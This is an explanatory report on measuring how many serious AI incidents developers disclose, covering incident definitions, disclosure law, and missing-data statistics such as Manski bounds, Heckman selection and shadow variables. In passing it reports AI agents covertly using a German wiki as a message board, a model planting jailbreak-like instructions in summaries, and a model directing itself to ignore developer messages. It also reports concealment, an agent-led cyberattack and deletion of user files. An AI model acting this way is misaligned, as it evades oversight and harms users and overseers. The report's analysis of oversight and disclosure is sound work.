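# Shadow variables and exclusion restrictions for estimating the reporting rate of AI incidents

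## AI incidents, who must disclose them, and what the reporting rate measures

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or nearly causes harm. The developers of the most capable systems often learn of such events first and largely decide whether the public hears of them. The incidents they publish are therefore a selected sample of those that happen. The reporting rate is the share of serious incidents in a given period that the developer itself made public. Counting known incidents is not enough to calculate this rate, because the total includes incidents that nobody outside the company knows about.

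Some statistical methods for gaps of this kind rely on an extra variable. A shadow variable predicts how serious an incident is but has no direct link to the choice to disclose it. An instrument affects the choice to disclose but has no direct link to the incidents themselves. In each case, the assumption that this direct link is absent is called an exclusion restriction. Definitions and disclosure rules determine who records what about AI incidents, and therefore whether any variable meets either restriction.

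### What counts as an incident

No definition of an AI incident is generally accepted. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use the word for both harm events, which caused real-world damage, and near misses, which could have caused damage but did not. They call a flaw that has not yet led to any event a hazard and do not count it as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used by the main databases and regulators, which differ most in how they treat near misses.

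| Body or law | Term | What it covers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a public archive | AI incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system | Included |
| AIAAIC Repository, a public archive | AI incident | A sudden event that becomes public, disrupts or causes loss, and does or could do harm | Included |
| OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | AI incident | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Excluded |
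| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | Excluded |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Three kinds of actual harm, and one kind of deception by a model | Only the deception |

The definition of an incident affects what a reporting rate measures. Under the AIAAIC definition, an event that a developer keeps secret is not an incident, so there would be no hidden incidents to measure. The OECD and EU definitions exclude cases where an AI agent breaks out of its test environment but does no damage. Much of the public argument of 2026 concerned failures of containment and oversight. A threshold for "serious" that excluded near misses would drop many of these failures, so a useful threshold has to include events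 that could have done grave harm.

Counting incidents is also an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues, because it is unclear where one incident ends and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. OpenAI published six incidents on 16 September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that one of them covered 27 summaries into which a model had inserted jailbreak-like instructions, and another covered uploads to public websites in October and again in January. Counting each occurrence separately would give more than thirty incidents.

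### Publication, confidential reports and revelation by others

People outside a company can learn about an incident in three ways. The developer can publish it or report it to a public authority, which may keep the report confidential. Or someone else, such as a journalist, a victim or an outside researcher, can reveal it. Only publication by the developer counts towards the reporting rate.

This distinction is easy to lose in practice. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents had used a dormant German wiki as a message board, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. The European Commission then confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. A regulator in Brussels could therefore count the incident as reported, but for the reporting rate it is undisclosed,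 because OpenAI's public statement came after the Reuters report.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text from an archive of AI legislation, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

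These reports are not public, because SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The state's portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, takes confidential submissions from developers and members of the public. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The yearly report could show roughly how many critical safety incidents were reported to the state, but an analyst could not use it to match a confidential report to a published one.

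Most of the incidents of 2026 appear to fall outside the duty altogether, and the reason is the definition. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), if death or bodily injury results;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
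4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such conduct and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The Act limits "catastrophic risk" to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, partly fits this description because AI agents carried out a cyberattack, and the Act lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the relevant kinds of conduct. But according to Fried and Sabin's summary of OpenAI's account, the agents exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to limited private data, which falls far short of either threshold. The clauses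 on stolen weights and on loss of control also do not apply without an injury.

The remaining clause, on deception, is more open to argument because it requires no harm. Several of the incidents that OpenAI published in September involved concealment, and one model had written itself directions to ignore developer messages. Behaviour like this arguably counts as a deceptive technique, and an ordinary training run is not an evaluation designed to elicit it. It is doubtful whether the behaviour meets the clause's last requirement, a material increase in catastrophic risk. The Act does not say how to measure such an increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether one has occurred.

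State officials read the law narrowly in the Hugging Face case, saying that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Legislators chose some of this narrowness. A bill analysis by the California State Assembly lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". State officials have other ways to compel disclosure. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but a subpoena follows a known incident and does not bring unknown ones to light.

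California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Its final version uses California's definition instead, Sidhu and colleagues report, so it is likely to exclude the same incidents. The Act applies from 2027 and does not require public disclosure, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*.

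The EU AI Act has a wider definition, with no minimum of 50 casualties. Its Article 73, which concerns high-risk AI systems, sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The large developers fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and requires reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both periods start when the provider becomes aware of the event. An abandoned wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any of these categories,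 so OpenAI's report to the Commission may have gone beyond what the code required.

Mengesha and colleagues note that European authorities have no mandate to publish or centralize the reports they receive. They found no AI-specific reporting duty outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. Wei and Heim also count China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. In the EU, California and New York, developers must inform an authority but can choose whether to tell the public.

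### Voluntary disclosure and the proposals to extend the law

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 together with the six incidents, sets rules for that choice in cases where a model behaves contrary to human intentions. Under the procedure Fried and Sabin describe, any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI commits to publishing a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them.

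Unlike the earlier practice of deciding case by case, this gives outsiders something to check. The constraint is still weak because the company assigns the tracks, no outside body can enforce the deadlines, and security and legal obligations can delay the details. It also binds only one developer. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company acted voluntarily because there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards.

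OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. On 18 November, the Governor of California presented recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, mandatory outside testing and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and SB 53 still sets the reporting duty as of late 2026.

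### From an event to a public record

An event must pass through several filters before it enters the public record, and the legal duty to disclose is only one of them. Someone has to notice the event first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company may do so through automated monitoring, employees who raise an alarm, user feedback, notices from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, a figure that excludes any incidents nobody detected.

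Some harms are hard for any single company to notice because the signs are spread across cloud providers, business customers and the makers of applications built on a model. Near misses are even harder to notice because there is no injured person to complain. Other high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

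After an event is detected, staff decide whether it qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is, often while handling many alerts. Investigators then establish its cause and scope, and the company determines whether any law requires it to report. The company therefore employs the people who assign the severity and also decides whether to disclose, which matters for any method that assumes the recorded severity is accurate.

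An incident can pass every earlier stage and still not be published because the company decides against it. According to Nolan, Reuters quoted unnamed OpenAI employees in the wiki case who had known about the agents' activity for weeks and said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. If the employees' account is right, the company had detected the incident and chosen not to publish it.

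### The reporting rate and its two parts

Let Y be the severity of an incident, with Y = 1 for a serious one and Y = 0 for a minor one. Let R = 1 if the developer itself made the incident public, and R = 0 otherwise. The reporting rate is the conditional probability

P(R = 1 | Y = 1).

The reporting rate is the probability that a serious incident became public through its developer. R stays at 0 if the developer only reports the incident confidentially to an authority or confirms it after someone else has revealed it.

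Now let D = 1 if the developer detected the incident. A developer cannot publish an incident of which it knows nothing, so the rate is a product:

P(R = 1 | Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1) × P(R = 1 | D = 1, Y = 1).

The first factor is the chance that the developer detects a serious incident. The second is the chance that it discloses a serious incident it has detected.

In an invented example, a complete register lists the 1,000 incidents that one developer's systems caused in a year, 200 of them serious and 800 minor. The developer detected 150 of the serious incidents and published 60 of those. Its chance of detecting a serious incident was therefore 150/200, or 75%, its chance of disclosing one it had detected was 60/150, or 40%, and its reporting rate for serious incidents was 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30. It knew about 90 of the 140 serious incidents it did not publish and had missed the other 50.

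The two groups need different remedies. SB 53 starts its 15-day deadline at discovery and the EU code starts its deadlines at awareness, so both directly affect only the second factor, the share of detected incidents that are disclosed. If a law made this developer publish every incident it detected, its reporting rate would rise to 75%. If it instead detected every incident but disclosed the same share of them, the rate would rise to only 40%. The 30% rate alone does not show whether a company is hiding incidents or failing to look for them.

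A reporting rate needs a cut-off date for publication as well as a period and a threshold of severity, because the denominator covers incidents that happened in the period, and some may be published much later. OpenAI described its six September reports as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the incidents to the previous October. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI took about five months or more to notice at least one incident, which explains part of the delay in publication. Anyone who had calculated the rate for that October in the following August would have counted the incident as undisclosed.

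Researchers have estimated reporting rates in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which found that 91% reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. That figure covers reports to a regulator from many parties, so it does not predict the rate for AI developers, but it does show that a reporting rate can be estimated from data. Voluntary systems do not always come close to that rate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that reliance on voluntary reporting in US healthcare had led to missing incidents and data that analysts could not compare.

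### Why counts from the news give no reporting rate

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors filter them before publication. The OECD's monitor searches the media for reports and classifies them, and an AI system writes the summaries and explanations. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases of this kind contain thousands of incidents.

Database entries vary in what they represent. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records direct harm to users, and the monitor labels it an incident. The same monitor also collects hazards, and it includes *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), in which the new event was a company reorganisation. One entry can also cover many cases. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database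 for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two cases of harm and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025, because some entries describe whole groups of users.

Mengesha and colleagues judge that the databases hold only a fraction of all AI harms. The databases also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English relative to slow, diffuse ones. A raw count depends on how much people use AI systems, how often each use causes harm, and how likely people are to observe and report incidents. An increase in any of the three could explain why monthly totals in the OECD monitor have been rising.

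Better coverage of the news would not solve the problem, because an incident that nobody reveals produces no news. Suppose that, of the serious incidents in the imaginary register, the developer published 60 and outsiders uncovered another 20. A perfect database of public incidents would contain those 80 serious incidents, and the developer would have published 75% of them. The true reporting rate would be 30%, because the register also holds 120 serious incidents that nobody revealed.

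Without the rate, a rise in disclosures is hard to interpret. If the imaginary developer published 90 serious incidents the next year instead of 60, its systems might have become more dangerous, with 300 serious incidents instead of 200 and an unchanged reporting rate of 30%. Or it might have had the same 200 incidents but become more open or better at detecting them, raising the rate to 45%. In that case, a regulator who punished the company for the higher count would discourage the openness and detection that regulators want.

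OpenAI's announcement of September 2026 is a real example of this problem. OpenAI made six disclosures on one day, together with a new disclosure procedure and after weeks of criticism over the wiki, which suggests greater candour. But Chen also told Fried and Sabin that model capabilities had grown faster than the company expected and that its security controls had been insufficient, both of which would tend to produce more incidents. The six disclosures could therefore reflect greater candour, more incidents, or both.

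## Why disclosed incidents alone do not reveal the reporting rate

OpenAI's six disclosures of September 2026 were hard to interpret partly because nobody outside the company knew the total number of incidents. Knowing the total would help less than one might expect. Suppose a regulator keeps a confidential register of all the incidents one developer's systems caused in a year, and discloses only that it has 1,000 entries. The developer has published 380 of these incidents, 80 serious and 300 minor. The severity of the other 620 is not public. These figures are illustrative and replace those in the earlier example.

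A complete register is a generous assumption, since some real incidents appear on no list at all. Even so, an outsider cannot calculate the reporting rate, which is

80 / (80 + the number of serious incidents among the 620).

Any value for the unknown number amounts to an assumption about why the developer left those 620 incidents unpublished.

### Three reasons why data can be missing

Statisticians classify missing-data problems by the process that makes the data missing. The classification goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examines when an analyst may safely ignore that process. Here, the process is the missingness mechanism π(y), the probability that the developer discloses an incident of severity y.

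Data are missing completely at random if disclosure does not depend on anything about the incident. For example, a developer might give each incident a random case number from 1 to 1,000 and publish those numbered 1 to 380. Serious and minor incidents would have the same chance of publication, so the reporting rate would be 38%, apart from random variation.

Data are missing at random if disclosure depends only on what the analyst can see for every incident. Under OpenAI's disclosure framework, for example, complex cases involving third parties generally take longer to publish, so fewer of them will be public on any given date. Suppose the register shows that 500 of 1,000 incidents involved a third party. The developer has published 80 of those 500, including 32 serious ones, and 300 of the 500 purely internal incidents, including 48 serious ones. If severity did not otherwise affect disclosure,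 the published incidents in each group would be representative of that group. About 40% of the third-party incidents and 16% of the internal ones would then be serious, which makes 200 + 80 = 280 serious incidents and a reporting rate of 80/280, or 28.6%. The 38% of all incidents that were published would be the wrong estimate of this rate, but the analyst could correct it.

Data are missing not at random, or nonignorable, if disclosure depends on the hidden value even after the analyst has adjusted for everything on record. This would happen if the developer were less willing to publish a grave third-party incident than a trivial one. The analyst can't correct for this by comparing incidents of equal severity, because severity is unknown for the 620.

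Whether a developer discloses an AI incident very probably depends on how serious the incident is. A serious incident exposes the developer to lawsuits, new regulation and bad publicity, which are reasons to stay silent. It is also more likely to have victims who may talk to journalists, which is a reason to disclose it first. Greater severity could therefore make disclosure more or less likely, and the direction may differ between levels of severity. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) cites research on surveys in which people with very low and very high earnings were the least likely to report them, and research on online reviews in which people with extreme opinions were the most likely to post.

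One ambiguity in these definitions matters for incidents. Rubin's condition for missing at random was that the probability of the observed pattern of missing data is "the same for all possible values of the missing data", so it concerns only the pattern that occurred. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) shows that most later authors use a stronger condition, which covers every pattern that could have occurred. The paper describes a dispute over a dataset with no missing values, in which a value's chance of being recorded had depended on the value itself. Heitjan, following Rubin, called the data missing at random, and Diggle disagreed. The same question arises for a developer that published everything in a quiet year but would have concealed a disaster. The stronger condition is the relevant one for judging how a developer decides what to publish,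 because it also covers what the developer would have done if the disaster had happened.

### The range that fits the data

Without any assumption about the mechanism, the published data still rule out some reporting rates. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out the reasoning, which he first proposed in 1989. The overall share of serious incidents is a weighted average of the shares among disclosed and undisclosed ones:

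P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0).

The analyst knows every term except P(Y = 1 | R = 0), the share of serious incidents among those the developer did not disclose. As a probability, it must lie between 0 and 1. Write q for P(Y = 1, R = 1), the share of all incidents that are both serious and disclosed, and m for P(R = 0), the share that are undisclosed. Setting the unknown term to 0 and then to 1 gives

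q ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ q + m.

The width of this range is m, the share of missing data. In the register q is 0.08 and m is 0.62, so between 8% and 70% of the incidents were serious. The reporting rate is q divided by P(Y = 1), and its range follows directly:

q / (q + m) ≤ P(R = 1 | Y = 1) ≤ 1.

For the register, the lower limit on the reporting rate is 0.08/0.70, or 11.4%. The upper limit is 100% whatever the numbers are, because as long as the severity of unpublished incidents is unknown, no one can use records of published incidents to refute a developer's claim to have disclosed everything serious. The reporting rate is therefore bounded but not identified, since even unlimited data of this kind would not narrow it to a single value.

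Chen and colleagues describe the same range in terms of the mechanism. A pair of disclosure probabilities fits the data if the numbers of serious and minor incidents it implies add up to the total, which for the register means

0.08 / π(1) + 0.30 / π(0) = 1.

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation. Five of them are:

| Serious incidents among the 620 | Serious incidents in total | Reporting rate, π(1) | Share of minor incidents disclosed, π(0) |
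|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 32.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% | 33.3% |
| about 131 | about 211 | 38% | 38% |
| 320 | 400 | 20% | 50% |
| 620 | 700 | 11.4% | 100% |

The developer in the second row publishes four in five of its serious incidents. The developer in the fourth row publishes only one in five, but its systems caused four times as many serious incidents. Both would therefore publish 80 serious and 300 minor incidents out of 1,000.

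In the middle row, disclosure does not depend on severity, but the simplicity of this assumption is not evidence that it is true. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) note in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that observed data generally cannot verify the assumption that data are missing at random. They also give an example in which data missing not at random and data missing completely at random have the same observed distribution, even though the complete data are normally distributed in both cases. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) gives the basic reason, which is that an analyst would need the missing data to check a model of why they are missing.

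### Why more incidents of the same kind do not help

Suppose the register grew to 10,000 incidents in the same proportions, with 800 serious and 3,000 minor ones published and 6,200 undisclosed. The reporting rate for serious incidents could still be as low as 800/7,000, or 11.4%, if every undisclosed incident were serious, and as high as 100% if none were. More data would not narrow this range because each new batch would also include undisclosed incidents of unknown severity.

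Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which disappears as the sample grows, from an identification problem, which does not. Only better data or further assumptions can reduce an identification problem. A confidence interval measures only the imprecision. An analyst who assumed that disclosure did not depend on severity could use the larger register to estimate a rate of 38% with a very narrow interval, even if the true rate were 20%. Better data would add information about the 620, such as a shadow variable Z recorded for every incident.

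The range from 11.4% to 100% is wide, but Manski argues that researchers should accept a wide range when the data and credible assumptions support nothing narrower. He recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later dismissed the resulting values as too large to be useful. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He considers the "missing at random" assumption rarely credible for observational data, as opposed to data from an ideal randomised experiment.

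An analyst can narrow the range without assuming enough to get a single number. If the analyst assumes only that the developer is no more likely to disclose a serious incident than a minor one, the range shrinks to between 11.4% and 38%, because the overall figure of 38% is an average of the two disclosure rates. The opposite assumption, that serious incidents are at least as likely to be disclosed, gives a range from 38% to 100%. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about whether severity makes disclosure more or less likely, and the published incidents provide no evidence about that.

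### Choosing a formula for the mechanism

Many analysts want a single number and get it by assuming a mathematical form for the mechanism. The best-known model of this type comes from Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, who applied it to women's labour supply. It needs a numerical severity score S in place of the two labels. Applied to incidents, and with X as a single number, it has two equations:

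S = α + βX + V, and the developer discloses the incident if γ₀ + γ₁X + ε ≥ 0.

V and ε stand for everything unrecorded that affects severity and disclosure respectively. The model assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with the variance of ε set to 1. If their covariance σ is negative, the developer tends to hold back incidents that are more severe than X would suggest. The average score of the disclosed incidents with X = x is then

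α + βx + σ × φ(t)/Φ(t), where t = γ₀ + γ₁x,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last term is the selection bias. The analyst works out t from the share of incidents disclosed at each value of x, estimates σ from the scores, and subtracts the bias.

Because x appears in both the straight line α + βx and the correction, only the correction's curvature separates the two, and it comes from the assumption of normality. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable*, note that the model's estimates can be poor unless some variable affects selection without affecting the outcome.

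With only the labels "serious" and "minor", even the normal assumption does not determine the reporting rate. In *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection*, Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Luo (2018) count three parameters in the model (how common the outcome is, how common disclosure is and the correlation between them) but only two free probabilities in the data. In the register, these probabilities are the 38% of incidents that the developer disclosed and the 21% of disclosed incidents that were serious. Assuming a correlation of 0 gives a reporting rate of 38%, but a correlation of −1 gives 11.4% and a correlation of 1 gives 100%, so the model does not narrow the assumption-free range.

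Numerical scores contain more information, but a plausible formula can still allow more than one answer. *Identifiability of Normal and Normal Mixture Models With Nonignorable Missing Data* (Miao, Ding and Geng, 2015) gives two models in which scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and the chance of disclosure follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve common in applied statistics. In the first, the average score is 1 and the log odds of disclosure at score s are s − 1.5, so disclosure becomes more likely as severity rises. In the second, the average score is 2 and the log odds are 1.5 − s, so disclosure becomes less likely. Raising the average from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of incidents at each score by e^(s − 1.5), and reversing the curve divides their chance of disclosure by the same factor, so both models produce the same number of disclosed incidents at every level of severity.

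If a serious incident is one with a score above 2, the two models compare as follows:

| | Disclosure rises with severity | Disclosure falls with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all incidents disclosed | about 40% | about 40% |
| Share of all incidents that are serious | 16% | 50% |
| Reporting rate for serious incidents | about 73% | about 23% |

Miao and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity disappears if the analyst knows whether disclosure rises or falls with severity, or if a probit curve, which is based on the normal distribution, replaces the logistic one. With normal scores, the probit version is equivalent to Heckman's model. The probit and logistic curves look much alike over most of their range. The proof depends on how fast each approaches zero, and there are hardly any data there because the developer would almost never disclose such incidents.

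Miao and colleagues show that when X is recorded, a model with a logistic curve and normal scores is ambiguous only for special combinations of its parameters, and that an analyst can test for these. But the test is valid only if the scores are normal, and the analyst sees only the scores of incidents the developer chose to disclose. If those scores are skewed, the developer could have filtered a symmetric distribution, or severity could have been skewed to begin with. There is no obvious reason to expect the severity of AI incidents to follow a bell curve, and a few extreme events may account for most of the harm.

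Dropping the normal assumption removes this source of identification. In *Selection Without Exclusion*, Honoré and Hu (2020) describe it as well understood that the classical models are then not identified without an exclusion restriction, and they derive bounds instead. Kim and Lee have since developed a method that needs neither the normal assumption nor the restriction, but it requires at least one continuous variable in X and a selection process that is nonlinear in a suitable way. The method recovers the slope β, which shows how severity changes with X, but it cannot separate the intercept α from the selection bias. The slope may be all that matters in their application, which is wage gaps. But the reporting rate depends on how many of the 1,000 incidents were serious, and so on the overall level of severity, which the slope alone does not determine.

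## Shadow variables: how a variable left out of the disclosure choice identifies it

One more column in the register could replace the range of 11.4% to 100% with a single value. Suppose the regulator runs an automated tool over the logs of all 1,000 incidents and marks each one as high alarm (Z = 1) or low alarm (Z = 0). The tool makes mistakes, so the mark is only a clue to severity. The developer never sees the marks. The regulator publishes them and nothing else about the 620 undisclosed incidents.

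The mark is a shadow variable if it meets two conditions, which Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, state as follows:

1. Z is independent of R given Y and X. Among incidents with the same severity and the same recorded features, those with a high mark are no more and no less likely to be public than those with a low mark.
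2. Z is associated with Y given X. Among incidents with the same recorded features, the mark helps to predict severity.

The first condition is the exclusion restriction and the second is relevance. The exclusion restriction allows Z and disclosure to be correlated across the register. If the developer holds back serious incidents, and high marks go mostly to serious incidents, incidents with high marks will be disclosed less often. The restriction requires only that severity and X account for all of that correlation.

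### Where the idea and its names come from

Several statisticians and economists used the exclusion restriction in the early 2000s, mainly to estimate models whose mathematical form they had already assumed. In *A New Instrumental Method for Dealing with Endogenous Selection* (2008; journal version 2010), D'Haultfoeuille proved that the restriction identifies the missingness mechanism without an assumed formula for it, provided that Z and Y are strongly enough associated.

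Wang, Shao and Kim (2014), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach for Identification and Estimation with Nonignorable Nonresponse*, called such a variable a nonresponse instrument. They assumed a form for the response probability but not for the distribution of the data, and applied the method to a Korean survey of labour and income. The term "shadow variable" comes from Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen. Z appears in the model of the outcome but not in the model of missingness, where it is "shadowed out", as Zhao and Ma (2019) put it in *A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism*. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) treats the two names as synonyms. The older name can be confused with an instrument in the economists' sense, the only sense in which this report uses the word.

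### A parent's report and a missing teacher's report

The standard illustration is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. The researchers wanted to know how many pupils their teachers would judge to have psychological problems. Of the 2,486 children, 1,061 had no teacher's report, and whether a teacher filled in the form may have depended on what the teacher would have written. Every child had a separate report from a parent.

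Miao and colleagues argue that the parent's report is a valid shadow variable. Parent and teacher assess the same child, so their reports are likely to be highly correlated, and the parent's opinion is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds once the teacher's own opinion is held fixed. In the register, severity corresponds to the teacher's assessment, disclosure to the teacher returning the form, and the alarm mark to the parent's report.

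The argument about the teacher's response is plausible but open to challenge. A worried parent might have urged the teacher to complete the form, in which case the parent's report would be directly related to whether the teacher responded. According to Zhao and Ma, the original analysis, *Using auxiliary data for parameter estimation with non‐ignorably missing outcomes* (Ibrahim, Lipsitz and Horton, 2001), modelled the teacher's response using the parent's report in place of the teacher's own assessment, which made the missing data ignorable. Statisticians have therefore used the same variable in the same dataset under two incompatible assumptions.

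Zhao and Ma chose a different shadow variable, whether a father figure was present in the household, because it was unrelated to missingness in a model that Ibrahim and colleagues had fitted. For a physically healthy child with a father figure at home, the coefficients that Zhao and Ma report imply a 15% chance of psychological problems if the analyst uses only the children with a teacher's report. The method of Ibrahim and colleagues also gives 15%, but the shadow variable method gives 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 48%.

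A shadow variable can be a second measurement of the outcome, as here, or it can be a cause or consequence of the outcome. D'Haultfoeuille's example of a cause is the local price of drugs, which affects whether people take drugs but probably not whether they answer a survey question about it. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (Shan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a consequence. About 36% of the data on drinking is missing from the American health survey it studies. The shadow variable is alcoholic hepatitis, because long-term drinking causes it and laboratory data reveal it whether or not the patient admits to drinking.

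Each of these choices depends on an argument about how people decide to respond, and some arguments are weaker than others. In a Chinese housing survey, 587 of 3,126 households did not know the current value of their home. Miao and colleagues use the original price as a shadow variable, on the assumption that, among homes of equal current value, it does not affect whether owners know that value. But recent buyers probably paid more than people who bought an equivalent home long ago, and they may also know the market better. If so, the original price predicts a missing answer even among homes of equal value.

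### The identifying equation

The derivation takes three steps. For incidents with Z = z, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(Y = y, R = 1 | z) = P(Y = y | z) × P(R = 1 | Y = y, Z = z).

Under the exclusion restriction, the last factor does not depend on z, so it equals π(y). Dividing both sides by π(y) leaves P(Y = y | z), the share of incidents with mark z that have severity y. These shares must add up to 1, and therefore

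Σ P(Y = y, R = 1 | z) / π(y) = 1 for every value z,

where the sum runs over all levels of severity. The analyst can observe every numerator, since it concerns disclosed incidents only. The unknowns are the disclosure probabilities π(y). If the analyst also uses recorded features X, the same equation holds separately for each value of X.

Z gives us one equation for each of its values instead of a single equation for the whole register, and the unknowns are the same in all of them.

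The derivation also requires every π(y) to be above zero. If a developer never published serious incidents, there would be none to scale up, and no shadow variable could identify how many it had withheld.

### Solving the example

Suppose the published incidents divide as in the first four rows below. The numbers are again illustrative, and the last two rows follow from the solution.

| | High alarm (Z = 1) | Low alarm (Z = 0) | All |
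|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Serious, disclosed | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Minor, disclosed | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Undisclosed | 340 | 280 | 620 |
| Serious, undisclosed (inferred) | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Minor, undisclosed (inferred) | 100 | 200 | 300 |

Write a for 1/π(1) and b for 1/π(0). Each published serious incident then stands for a serious incidents in the register, and each published minor one for b minor incidents. The identifying equation, multiplied by 500, becomes

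60a + 100b = 500 for the high alarms, and
20a + 200b = 500 for the low alarms.

Multiplying the second equation by 3 and subtracting the first gives 500b = 1,000, so b = 2 and a = 5. The developer therefore disclosed 50% of its minor incidents and 20% of its serious ones. The register contains 80 × 5 = 400 serious incidents, of which 320 are undisclosed. Of the possibilities that fitted the published totals, only this one also fits the alarm marks.

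The solution reflects the developer's lower disclosure rate for high alarms (160 of 500, or 32%) than for low alarms (220 of 500, or 44%). If severity had played no part in disclosure, these rates would have been equal, because the mark has no influence of its own on disclosure. Serious incidents are more common among the high alarms, so the lower rate there indicates that the developer was less likely to disclose serious incidents.

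The equations need the value of Z for each published incident, but for the rest of the register they need only the totals of 500 and 500. D'Haultfoeuille notes that such totals can come from a separate source, such as a census or administrative records. A regulator could therefore supply the totals without releasing anything about individual undisclosed incidents.

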